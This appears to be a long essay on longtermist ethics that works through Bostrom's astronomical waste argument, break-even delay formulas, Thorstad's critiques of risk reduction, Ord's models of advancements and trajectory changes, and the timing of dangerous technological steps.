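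Newberry replies that the Doomsday Argument is widely disputed. One rival principle holds that a person is more likely to exist if more people exist, which exactly cancels the argument's effect. Newberry also notes that the argument gives a probability distribution with an infinite mean, so it does not make the expected number of future lives small. That is correct, but it will reassure only someone willing to let vanishingly small probabilities settle the question. The better reply is that the argument supplies at most a starting point, which evidence about technology and risk can change.

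### Would digital minds count?

The highest estimates assume that a simulated mind would have experiences. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt this, and think consciousness may depend on the biology of a living brain. If they are right, a computer could reproduce everything a person says and does without experiencing anything.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for conscious machines, and that it would be overconfident to feel even nearly certain that they will never exist. Newberry cites surveys in which most experts expected machines to match human abilities eventually. This is weaker support than it looks, because the experts were asked what machines would be able to do, not whether they would feel anything, and Newberry accepts that such machines need not be people in the moral sense.

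A 1 per cent chance that digital minds are conscious would reduce 10⁵⁸ lives to an expected 10⁵⁶, which is still an enormous number. But a civilisation that used most of its stars' energy to run digital minds would have little left for biological people, and if the digital minds weren't conscious, it would support few conscious lives at all.

Even if digital minds are conscious, it may be a mistake to count them in human lives. A commenter on the *Superintelligence* passage on the discussion site LessWrong argues that digital beings might be practically immortal, easy to copy and capable of much stronger pleasures than ours. They might also live in swarms in which no individual has a clear identity. There may be no good way to say how many human lives such a swarm is worth. Newberry assumes that "human-life-equivalents" will remain a meaningful unit, and Greaves and MacAskill define "human"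 to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status.

Differences in speed and lifespan are fairly easy to deal with. Bostrom counts every hundred years of subjective experience as one life, so a mind running a thousand times faster than ours would complete a life in about five weeks. A mind that experienced a billion years would count as ten million lives.

Minds of different sizes are harder to count. A mind that uses as much computing as a million human brains counts as a million lives by computation but as one by headcount, and neither number measures its well-being. Copies are also hard to count, because people disagree about whether running the same happy life twice is twice as good as running it once.

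The commenter accepts that the future could be huge and that we should be careful with it, and objects only to the precise-looking numbers. But any comparison of future minds with people alive today needs a common unit. Someone who thought a century of digital life was worth a millionth of a century of human life would have to cut the estimate from 10⁵⁸ to 10⁵².

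## How long a delay is a small reduction in risk worth?

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what share of the future humanity loses by waiting and how much waiting improves the chance of having that future.

### The break-even delay

Let V be the value of the future if humanity starts settling the stars on schedule, and p the probability that it gets that far. The expected value is then pV. Now suppose people choose a more cautious path, which takes d years longer but raises the probability to p + Δp. Each year of delay loses a fraction λ of the value, so the expected value becomes

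(p + Δp) × V × (1 − λd)

Caution is better if this is greater than pV. V appears on both sides and cancels out. As long as λd is no more than a few per cent, what remains is very nearly

Δp / p > λd

A delay is worth accepting only if it raises the probability of eventually reaching the stars by a larger proportion than the fraction of the future lost by waiting. The longest delay worth accepting is that proportional rise divided by λ, the fraction of the future lost per year of delay.

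A one-point rise in p can justify a longer delay when humanity's prospects are worse, because the proportional gain is larger. A rise from 50 to 51 per cent is a proportional gain of 2 per cent, while a rise from 10 to 11 per cent is a gain of 10 per cent. Any risk people face during the delay must also be subtracted from the rise in p, and it is disputed whether slower progress would lower the total risk at all.

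Bostrom published no calculation for his claim that cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, but one is easy to reconstruct from the lifespan of galaxies. If the future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable, each year of delay loses a billionth of its value, so λ is 10⁻⁹. A proportional gain of 1 per cent then justifies a delay of 0.01 ÷ 10⁻⁹ years, or 10 million years. The full figure is higher because galaxies last longer than a billion years and one percentage point is always a proportional gain of at least 1 per cent.

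If the only loss comes from galaxies moving out of reach, at one part in 5 billion a year, λ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the same gain justifies a delay of 50 million years. Ord says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion.

The formula also shows that Bostrom exaggerates when he claims that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. If λ is 10⁻⁹, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it raises that probability by at least one part in 100 million. A precaution that took ten years and raised it by one part in a billion would not be worth the delay. Few real decisions are that close, so the exaggeration matters little as long as λ is as small as he supposes.

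### How the answer changes with λ

| Why a year's delay loses value | λ | Longest delay worth a 1% proportional gain | Proportional gain needed for a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies move out of reach | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50 million years | 1 in 500 million |
| One year of a billion goes unused | 10⁻⁹ | 10 million years | 1 in 100 million |
| Extinction risk of 1% per century, for ever | 10⁻⁴ | 100 years | 0.1% |
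| Extinction risk of 20% per century, for ever | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 years | about 2% |
| Discount of 1% per year on value | 10⁻² | 1 year | about 10% |

If several kinds of loss occur together, their rates add up, so the largest λ more or less settles the answer.

If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent per century, humanity's expected future is about 10,000 years. One year is about a ten-thousandth of that, however long the stars last. This is true even if growth after settlement is rapid, because a one-year delay makes every later stage of the future arrive a year later, and so makes humanity slightly less likely to survive until then.

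This reasoning assumes that risk accumulates over time whatever stage technology has reached, as it does with asteroid impacts. But if the danger comes from a future invention, a general delay postpones the danger along with the benefits. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, separates these cases. If an outside event fixes the date of humanity's end, achieving all progress a year sooner replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, perhaps much higher, quality. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses a year at today's quality. By the same reasoning, delaying everything by a year, the end included, would add a year and lose nothing.

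Most people who think that existential risk is high attribute it to technology rather than nature. Ord estimates the natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century. If only natural risk accumulated with the passing years, λ would be about 10⁻⁶ and a 1 per cent gain would justify a delay of 10,000 years. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify, because they came from technological progress but now threaten us every year that they exist.

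The discount in the last row applies to well-being itself. Economists usually discount money because people in the future will probably be richer and so gain less from each extra pound. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, accepts that reason but points out that it doesn't apply to well-being. He also rejects favouring benefits merely because they come sooner. Experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefit goes to someone else, and he sees strong moral reasons for treating people equally whenever they live. Uncertainty about survival is a better reason to give the future less weight, but the extinction rows of the table already include it.

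Anyone who discounts future well-being, even very slightly, cannot accept Bostrom's ranking as he states it. A discount of one part in a million per year would cut the 10 million years to about 10,000. At 1 per cent per year, speed and safety have to be traded off like any other competing goods.

### Does a dangerous future make safety less valuable?

Many estimates of the present danger are much higher than 1 per cent per century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that greater danger usually makes reducing it less valuable, although the opposite seems natural.

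His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future after this century is

v(1 − r) / r

This comes to four centuries' worth of value if r is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1 per cent. (The model counts a century's value only if humanity survives to the end of it, so the sum includes the present century on those terms.)

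Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything that follows. Multiplying the two gives the value of the reduction:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk level cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove, but survival leads to a shorter future. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value, whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. Removing all of it would gain only one century. But removing a fixed amount is worth more when the risk is lower. One percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when r is 20 per cent and half a century when r is 2 per cent.

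Under the same assumptions, safety justifies a shorter delay. Reducing this century's risk from 20 per cent to 18 per cent raises the chance of survival from 80 per cent to 82 per cent, a 2.5 per cent proportional gain. If later centuries are safe and only the loss of galaxies matters, that gain justifies a delay of about 125 million years. If every later calendar century carries a 20 per cent risk, it justifies a delay of about 11 years.

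Thorstad considers several changes to the model that might restore a very high value to reducing risk. One is to let the value of a century grow over time, perhaps with the cube of time if humanity spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 60 centuries like the present one if the risk per century, r, is 20 per cent, and about 75 million if r is 0.2 per cent. Another change is to reduce the risk in all future centuries as well as this one. Without growth, even a permanent 90 per cent cut is worth only 45 centuries like the present one if r starts at 20 per cent.

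Thorstad (2024) makes a related criticism in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom had claimed elsewhere that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, even if humanity never left the Earth. He multiplied this reduction by the 10¹⁶ people who might live here over the next billion years. But a billion years is 10 million centuries, and to have even one chance in 100 million of surviving them all, humanity would need the risk to average less than about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many estimates for this century, and people now alive have little control over the risks of the distant future.

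This is a good objection to treating a cut in this century's risk as an equal cut in the risk over all time. It matters less for the break-even formula, which uses proportional gains. The chance of reaching the far future is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest. Raising the first from 80 to 82 per cent raises the product by 2.5 per cent, however small the second is. Calendar risk that never ends does weaken the ranking, because it makes λ large.

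### If the danger passes

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity might be living through a "time of perils", in which our power to destroy ourselves has grown faster than our wisdom. If we survive it, the risk could fall to a low level and stay there. Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing risk enormously valuable if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one. The main part of the gain from reducing this century's risk is

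f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × value of the safe future

The first two terms give the extra chance of surviving this century, and the third is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. Thorstad sets r at 20 per cent and calculates the value, in centuries like the present one, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The last row of the table extends his formula to a safe future with an expected length of a billion years.

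| Risk per century once the danger has passed | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.00001% | about 160,000 | about 27,000 | about 4 |

Thorstad compares the short and long periods to two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of death every day. The first faces this risk only for a weekend and should spend a great deal on staying alive. The second faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left. The comparison is fair for the futures Thorstad considers, the safest of which lasts about a million years on average. But Bostrom is considering futures of billions of years. In the last row of the table, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth a delay of thousands of centuries even if the danger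 lasts a thousand years, and these figures assume that the population doesn't grow.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. He accepts that people may become more far-sighted, but finds no detailed account of how this would make the risk thousands of times smaller. Political unity would help, since each country now bears only part of the loss from a global catastrophe. But a country with 5 per cent of the world's people already bears a twentieth of that loss, so unity would make safety at most twenty times as important to its government. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but an engineered pathogen or hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. He leaves open whether advanced AI might end the danger by putting one authority in control.

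These are reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass, but the ranking holds even if we are far from confident. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that we know too little to be nearly sure either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. It also mentions that the economist Nicholas Stern used a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. A risk of 0.1 per cent gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and 0.01 per cent gives 10,000. Someone who found the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent, which is much nearer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. When we average over our uncertainty, the safer possibilities count for more because they contain most of the expected future.

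The effect is far stronger if lasting safety is possible. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that every century carries a 20 per cent risk, and a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls after this century to one in 10 million. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 2,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the unlikely safe future. A 1 per cent proportional gain still justifies a delay of almost 10 million years, because the dangerous futures hold so little of the total value that losing them would hardly matter.

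Thorstad could answer that even 1 per cent is generous. Risk would have to stay extremely low for millions of centuries, and each generation would have to make sacrifices for people it will never meet, without being able to make later generations do the same. A few reckless generations could undo the work of the others. Ord gives some reason for hope. A civilisation spread over many stars and galaxies would be much harder to destroy than one confined to one planet, and once cosmic expansion had isolated its parts, a disaster in one could not spread to the rest. But that safety comes only after settlement. If humanity faces a 1 per cent risk per century until it has spread widely, each year of delay lowers the chance of getting there by one part in 10,000, so a 1 per cent gain again justifies only about 100 years of delay.

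Bostrom's ranking therefore holds only if humanity has a real chance of becoming lastingly safe and can do so before reaching the stars. Value in the far future must also count almost as much as value now. Thorstad has shown how much the ranking depends on the chance of lasting safety, but his arguments do not make such safety so improbable that we can ignore it. If it is possible at all, most of the expected value comes from futures in which humanity achieves it, and the break-even delay remains very long.

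### What does a percentage point cost?

Reducing the risk by one percentage point may be worth a delay of 10 million years, but it may also be impossible. The formula compares outcomes and does not include the money or effort needed to bring them about. In their case for giving priority to the far future, Greaves and MacAskill treat the value of the future separately from our ability to affect it. They argue first that the future is likely to be vast, and then, using examples of existential risk, that people today can improve its prospects.

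Work on biological threats shows how much the second question matters. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed the money would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent, and that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years. On their highest estimate of the danger, two catastrophes every 10,000 years, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents.

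In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, an earlier version of his 2024 paper, Thorstad (2023) repeats the calculation with a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century. The cost per year of life rises to $50, because people saved from a pandemic may soon die of something else. If the spending reduces the danger only in this century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad takes about $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best health charities, so biosecurity is now worse value than malaria nets, where the original calculation made it much better value. But every version of the calculation assumes the 1 per cent cut. If $250 billion bought a cut of only 0.1 per cent, a year of life would cost about ten times as much in each version.

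The philosopher Christian Tarsney made a similar comparison, asking when spending $1 million on survival would do more good than spending it on health, where it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. If a civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of light speed, spending on survival does more good when the continuing extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If settlers also need a thousand years to build up each colony before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the threshold falls to about 0.15 per cent. Both thresholds depend on how much safety $1 million can buy.

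Thorstad still accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and that the world may well spend too little on them.

Safety is easier to compare with speed than with malaria nets, because speed costs money too. Suppose a government could spend a large sum either on bringing settlement forward by a year or on reducing existential risk. When λ is 10⁻⁹, safety is the better use of the money if it raises the chance of success by more than one part in a billion. A sum large enough to advance the whole of civilisation by a year could very probably do that. When λ is 10⁻⁴, the threshold is one part in 10,000, and the government would need evidence about what its safety programme could achieve.

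## Which changes made now would last, and how do they compare in value?

The break-even delay depends on λ, the fraction of the future's value that a year's delay loses. This fraction depends on how the value of humanity's existence varies over time. Ord sets out a way to calculate λ in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

He draws a curve showing how much value humanity produces each year. On the simplest utilitarian view, that value is all the happiness in the world that year minus all the suffering. The area under the curve, from now until humanity ends, is the value of the future. An action that alters the course of history changes the curve, and the resulting change in area is the good or harm the action does.

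This works only if we can assign value to each period of history and add it up. That is possible on the total view, and on views where an extra person adds less value when many others are alive at the same time. It fails if the value of history is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, because the value of a life today would then depend on how many people lived in other periods.

If humanity has τ years left, with an average value of v̄ per year, the future is worth v̄ × τ. It could be far more valuable than the present century because it is long, or because its years are better or more populous than ours. Ord thinks each of these factors could be a billion or more, and they multiply.

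### What is it worth to be a year ahead?

An advancement is a change that makes every later stage of history arrive earlier by the same amount of time. With a one-year advancement, the science, wealth and social reforms of 2050 would exist in 2049, those of 2051 in 2050, and so on for ever. On the graph, an advancement slides the curve to the left and a delay slides it to the right.

Ord shows that almost all of the curve cancels out when we calculate the value of an advancement. Suppose everything arrives d years sooner, while something outside human control, such as the death of the sun, fixes the date of humanity's end. If the next d years are worth A and everything after them is worth B, the original future is worth A + B. In the advanced future, humanity skips the first period, goes through the second d years early, and has d years left at the end for a further stretch of history, worth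 C, that it would otherwise never have reached. This future is worth B + C, so the improvement is C − A.

If value changes little over d years, A is about v(0) × d, where v(0) is the present value per year, and C is about v(τ) × d, where v(τ) is the value per year at the end. The advancement is therefore worth

(v(τ) − v(0)) × d

Now suppose that humanity's end comes from something that progress itself produces, such as a lethal invention. The end then comes d years sooner too, which leaves no time for C. Humanity gets only B, and the advancement is worth

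−v(0) × d

Suppose a year at the end is worth 1,000 times a year now. Being a year ahead then adds the equivalent of 999 present years if the end date is fixed, but loses the equivalent of one present year if the end also comes a year earlier.

Ord's advanced curve jumps ahead instantly. Real progress would pull ahead gradually, but he finds that this makes little difference. Gaining a whole year would be very hard, and he suggests that it might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

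Neither formula includes the length of the future. An advancement lasts forever, but it is worth no more in a billion-year future than in a million-year one, unless the extra time allows humanity to reach a better state.

### A future of a billion years

Suppose humanity will end on a fixed date a billion years from now, and the value of each year soon rises to a high level and stays there. Reaching that level a year sooner replaces one year like the present, worth little by comparison, with one more year at the high level. Since the future contains about a billion such years, the gain is about one billionth of its total value.

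Value might instead keep growing as humanity spreads through space. At a steady speed, the volume settled grows with the cube of time, so let v(t) = kt³, where k is a constant. Then

value of the final year = kτ³

value of the whole future = kτ⁴ / 4

The final year makes up 4/τ of the total, so a one-year advancement is worth about four billionths of the future. Ord adds that growth might be closer to the square of time if each new place offers a fixed stock of resources instead of a continuing stream. By the same reasoning, a one-year advancement would then be worth about three billionths.

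These fractions are also values of λ. If λ is four billionths, a 1 per cent proportional gain in the chance of success would justify a delay of 2.5 million years, compared with 10 million if λ is one billionth. But if value grew by 1 per cent a year until the end, λ would be 1 per cent, because being a year ahead would make every year 1 per cent better. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially over very long periods, because physics limits how fast resources can grow.

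The final year may also be a poor one, with the stars nearly burned out. An advancement then has little value under the formula, which depends only on the difference between the first year and the last. But faster progress today would not change when the stars burn out. Ord therefore considers a temporary advancement, which lasts until some later date, after which history continues as it would have anyway. Its value is the time gained multiplied by value per year at that date minus value per year now. This is greatest if the lead lasts until humanity's best year and then disappears. He thinks Bostrom had this kind of advancement in mind in 2003, with humanity reaching its full size sooner while the stars fade on the same schedule.

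Setting out a year earlier also saves about three galaxies that would otherwise recede out of range, which makes every later stage of a fully settled future larger by one part in 5.5 billion. In a billion-year future, this gain is worth less than the extra plateau year, but in a trillion-year future it is worth about 180 times as much, because the extra year is then only a trillionth of the total.

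### Speed-ups, gains and enhancements

Ord defines three other simple changes to the curve. One is a speed-up, which is a lasting increase in the rate at which history moves through its stages. With a 1 per cent speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The lead keeps growing, whereas the lead from an advancement stays the same size.

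A gain adds the same amount to the value of every future year. Saving a species from extinction could count as a gain if a species has value for as long as it exists. An enhancement multiplies the value of every future year by the same factor, as when better moral values lead every later generation to do 1 per cent more good.

The table gives Ord's formulas for small changes, along with his formula for reducing a near-term existential risk.

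| Change | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if the end moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of d years | (v(τ) − v(0)) × d | −v(0) × d |
| Speed-up by a factor s | (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × τ | −v̄ × (1 − 1/s) × τ |
| Gain of g per year | g × τ | the same |
| Enhancement by a factor m | (m − 1) × v̄ × τ | the same |
| Chance of survival raised by a factor r | (r − 1) × v̄ × τ | the same |

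If humanity speeds up by 1 per cent and the end date is fixed, it goes through its original history in about 99 per cent of the time and spends the rest at roughly the final level. If the end comes sooner too, humanity has the same history with 1 per cent less time at every stage. With a fixed end date, the speed-up adds about 3 per cent to the value of the future on the cubic path, but almost nothing if humanity would soon have reached a plateau anyway.

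A large figure like 3 per cent applies only if the speed-up would never have happened otherwise. Suppose someone finds a better way to organise research, which makes all progress 1 per cent faster, but someone else would have found it 20 years later. Over those 20 years, the lead grows to a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. After that, progress would have been equally fast either way, so the lead stays the same. The discovery is therefore an advancement of about ten weeks rather than a lasting speed-up, and is worth less than one billionth of the cubic future.

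Ord thinks the agricultural revolution would probably have happened anyway, since it happened independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree about whether the same is true of the industrial revolution. The phonetic alphabet seems to have been invented only once, so a few real speed-ups may be possible. Many other gains, though, may only arrive earlier than they would have otherwise. A scientific discovery helps everyone who comes later, but if another scientist would have made it ten years afterwards, the discoverer has contributed only those ten years of benefits, plus whatever advancement follows from having it early.

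Reducing existential risk avoids much of this difficulty, because an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. In Ord's example, the chance of survival rises from 80 to 81 per cent, a proportional gain of 1.25 per cent. In the billion-year plateau future, that gain is worth as much as an advancement of 12.5 million years.

For the same effort, safety work also looks much more valuable than speeding up progress. If it takes everyone's work for a year to put humanity a year ahead, a million people working for a year would put it ahead by about an hour. In the plateau future, the same people would do more good by working on safety if they raised the chance of survival by more than one part in 8 trillion. Some research surely advances progress much more than average work does, but even if these people's work were a thousand times as effective, the threshold would be only one part in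 8 billion. Ord concludes that progress could compete with risk reduction mainly through its side effects, such as better defences or wiser institutions.

### Does progress bring the end closer?

Ord argues in the Forethought essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the usual argument for progress fails if progress also brings humanity's end forward. People usually argue that science, technology and better values have made lives longer, freer and more prosperous, so having more of them sooner should make every later period better. We can't answer Ord's challenge by pointing to this history, because it doesn't show what will eventually end humanity.

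The end date would be fixed if humanity lasted until the sun burned out, or died in an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption. Progress might bring the end forward if the cause were nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy and decadence. Ord does not judge which kind of end is more likely, and he does not claim that progress is bad. He thinks economists have overlooked the problem because progress usually continues forever in their models. An endless curve can be moved any distance to the left and there will still be more of it to come. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year borrows its benefits from the next and the debt never falls due.

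One good reply is that the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain. If q is the probability that the end date is fixed, combining the two formulas for an advancement gives an expected value of

(q × v(τ) − v(0)) × d

This is positive whenever q is greater than v(0)/v(τ). If the final years will be ten times as good as the present, a probability above 10 per cent is enough, and if they will be a billion times as good, it only needs to be above one in a billion. So anyone who expects the future to be far better than the present can favour progress despite a large chance that it hastens the end.

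The reply assumes, however, that progress can change when a catastrophe happens but not how likely it is. In the billion-year plateau future, raising the chance of extinction by one in a billion would cancel the whole benefit of being a year ahead.

Ord mentions another possibility, that progress could skip a period of risk. Suppose each year at our present stage carries a probability h of ending everything, and the future is worth V if we survive. Skipping a year of this stage loses v(0) but avoids the risk, so it is worth about

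h × V − v(0)

Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over a century is equivalent to about 0.18 per cent a year. At that rate, skipping a year is worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 550 years like the present one. If the future is worth a million such years, skipping one year gains the value of about 1,800. This holds even if every later danger also arrives a year sooner.

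This is the strongest argument for general progress if its assumption is right. Ord's calculation treats the risk in our present stage as steady over time, so getting through the stage faster reduces the total risk. But if most of the risk comes from inventions that we have to face once, whatever our pace, going faster avoids very little of it, just as running across a minefield doesn't reduce the number of mines in your path.

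Progress might also bring protection against natural disasters sooner, but the natural risk is so low that this can add little. Another argument is that progress is fragile and stagnation would be worse. Ord accepts that his challenge does not refute this. A society might reasonably try to keep progress going even if progress will eventually destroy it, but that is not a reason to make discoveries a year earlier.

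Some defenders of progress distrust this way of reasoning. A contributor to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue* says that effective altruists are more willing than people in the progress movement to trust models that reach far beyond the evidence. That is a reasonable worry about any formula that includes the date when human history ends. But if we can't know how progress will affect the distant future, we also can't claim that its benefits will last forever. We can then count only the good it does over the next few generations, which may be considerable but is not astronomical.

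Another option is to advance only some kinds of progress. Ord is open to this, but points out that if progress as a whole turned out to be harmful while some parts of it were good, the remaining parts would have to be even worse than the whole. The case for progress could then become a case for moral and institutional progress, and perhaps for slowing technology down.

### Arriving sooner or going somewhere better

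General progress may matter little in the long run even if it does not hasten the end. Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, argues that speeding up progress gets us to the same place sooner, so it does not make the world much better unless there is some reason to hurry. If the steam engine had arrived fifty years earlier, many people in the eighteenth century might have lived better lives, but the world would not necessarily have been safer or kinder once it reached today's level of technology.

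Ord's formulas support Christiano's point about proportions, since being a year ahead adds only a billionth to the value of a billion-year future spent on a plateau. In absolute terms, though, one extra year for a civilisation covering billions of planets could contain more good than all of history so far. So Christiano's point is a reason to look for something better than general progress, but it does not show that progress is worth little.

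Nick Beckstead's better alternative is a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is and not just in when its stages arrive. He divides the benefits of good works into three kinds, according to the EA Forum entry *Speeding up development*. Curing a child's blindness has the proximate benefit that the child can see. It may also speed up development slightly, if the child grows up to contribute more to the economy. A trajectory change would alter the course development takes, and preventing extinction is the clearest example.

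Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Beckstead replied in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) that Bostrom's argument shows how much humanity's long-term potential matters, but gives no strong reason to think that reducing existential risk is the best way to protect or increase it. Other lasting changes might do as much. In restating the argument, Beckstead adds that the waste may lie in the quality of future lives as well as their number. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he claims more generally that our effect on the path our descendants take over the very long term is what matters most in expectation.

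In Ord's formulas, an enhancement and a reduction in risk both multiply the value of the whole future, so making every future year 1 per cent better is worth exactly as much as raising the chance of survival by 1 per cent of its present level. Maxipok leaves out enhancements. Suppose the founders of a space-faring civilisation adopt a constitution that wastes 1 per cent of the civilisation's resources, and later generations can never gather the majority needed to amend it. The loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, which has to be drastic, but it is as bad as a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole future.

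But most flaws are not like that constitution, because later generations will probably know more than we do and can correct many of our mistakes. They could not correct extinction. *Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term "trajectory changes" only for improvements other than preventing existential catastrophe, and requires them to be "sticky". Ord thinks the most plausible enhancements involve values or institutions that are about to become locked in, where an improvement must be made before lock-in and would then last.

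Any comparison with safety therefore has to include the chance of lock-in. Suppose a campaign would improve humanity's guiding values enough to make every future year 1 per cent better, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that the improvement would last and would not have happened anyway. In expectation, the campaign is worth about as much as a 0.1 per cent proportional rise in the chance of survival. In the billion-year plateau future, that is still worth as much as an advancement of a million years.

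## Does faster technological progress raise or lower the total risk?

Faster progress gets humanity past some dangers sooner, but it does less to reduce the dangers that come with new inventions and may make them worse. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the first kind state risks and the second step risks.

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Until people can deflect asteroids, for example, every year adds to the total risk of an impact. A step risk, also called a transition risk, arises once, when the world passes from one condition to another. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Any such risk came from the test itself, so delaying the test by a year would not have made it safer unless the physicists had learned something in the meantime.

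Bostrom infers that faster progress reduces state risks by shortening our exposure to them, while step risks depend on how well people have prepared. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* therefore finds no general presumption for or against postponing a step. It also suggests that natural dangers are mostly state risks and human-made ones mostly step risks, which would mean that most existential risk today comes from steps. Nuclear arsenals are an obvious exception, since they are a human-made state risk.

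Faster progress can do little to reduce natural risk, because that risk is already very low. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 that the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity is below one in 870,000 per year. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this figure in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) and leave natural risk out of their model. Such estimates are based on how long we have survived, since a much higher risk would probably have ended our lineage already. At one in 870,000 a year, a lineage has only about a one in ten chance of lasting two million years, and the genus *Homo* is older than that. If progress brought complete protection from natural risks ten years sooner, it would avoid at most about a one in 87,000 chance of extinction.

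The case for hurrying therefore rests on the human-made state risks. Bostrom thought the risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from advanced AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We see about 10²² stars and no sign of other civilisations, so something must usually stop life from spreading through space. It is probably not AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would be as visible as they would have been. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it may well be a danger that comes before AI, which would make waiting riskier than Bostrom thought. But the obstacle may lie behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins, and then the lack of visible civilisations is not evidence about our own prospects.

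### When is the best time to take a dangerous step?

A simple model shows how to weigh the two kinds of risk. Suppose humanity can end its present dangers by taking one dangerous step, such as the first use of a very powerful technology, and will be safe afterwards if it survives. While it waits, it faces a state hazard h, which is the probability of catastrophe per year given survival so far. The step would carry a probability P₀ of catastrophe today, and preparation reduces that probability at a rate k per year. The chance of surviving both the wait and the step is then

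e^(−ht) × (1 − P₀e^(−kt))

where t is the number of years that humanity waits.

If the step risk has fallen to P, another year of preparation reduces it by about kP. That year also costs about h × (1 − P), since a catastrophe while waiting destroys a future that humanity had a 1 − P chance of reaching. Humanity should wait as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and take the step when

kP = h(1 − P)

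or, rearranged, when P = h / (h + k). Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits this balance of safety against exposure to Binder (2021) and to Bostrom's 2026 work on the timing of AI.

Suppose the state hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the step risk starts at 10 per cent, and preparation reduces the step risk by 5 per cent of its current value each year. The first year of waiting cuts the step risk by about half a percentage point, while the state hazard lowers the chance of survival by 0.09 points. The yearly gain and loss become equal after 33 years, when the step risk has fallen to about 2 per cent. Waiting until then raises the chance of survival from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent.

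| State hazard per year | Yearly fall in step risk | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 33 years | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 years | just over 90% |
| 1% | 5% | none | 90% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 78 years | 99% |
| 1 in 870,000 (natural risk only) | 5% | 168 years | 99.98% |

Waiting also lets galaxies slip out of reach. This loss counts against waiting in the same way as the state hazard, but it adds only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. In the first row of the table, it shortens the best wait by about two minutes. If it were the only loss from waiting, the best wait would still be only about 340 years, because by then preparation would have removed almost all of the step risk. Bostrom's 10 million years is the longest delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk could justify, and the best wait is nowhere near that long unless safety improves extremely slowly.

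The best time to act also depends on whose survival the decision-maker cares about. With k at 5 per cent, humanity as a whole should accept a step risk of about 2 per cent if its state hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. A government that cared only about its own survival, and put its chance of being destroyed at 1 per cent a year, would accept a step risk of nearly 17 per cent.

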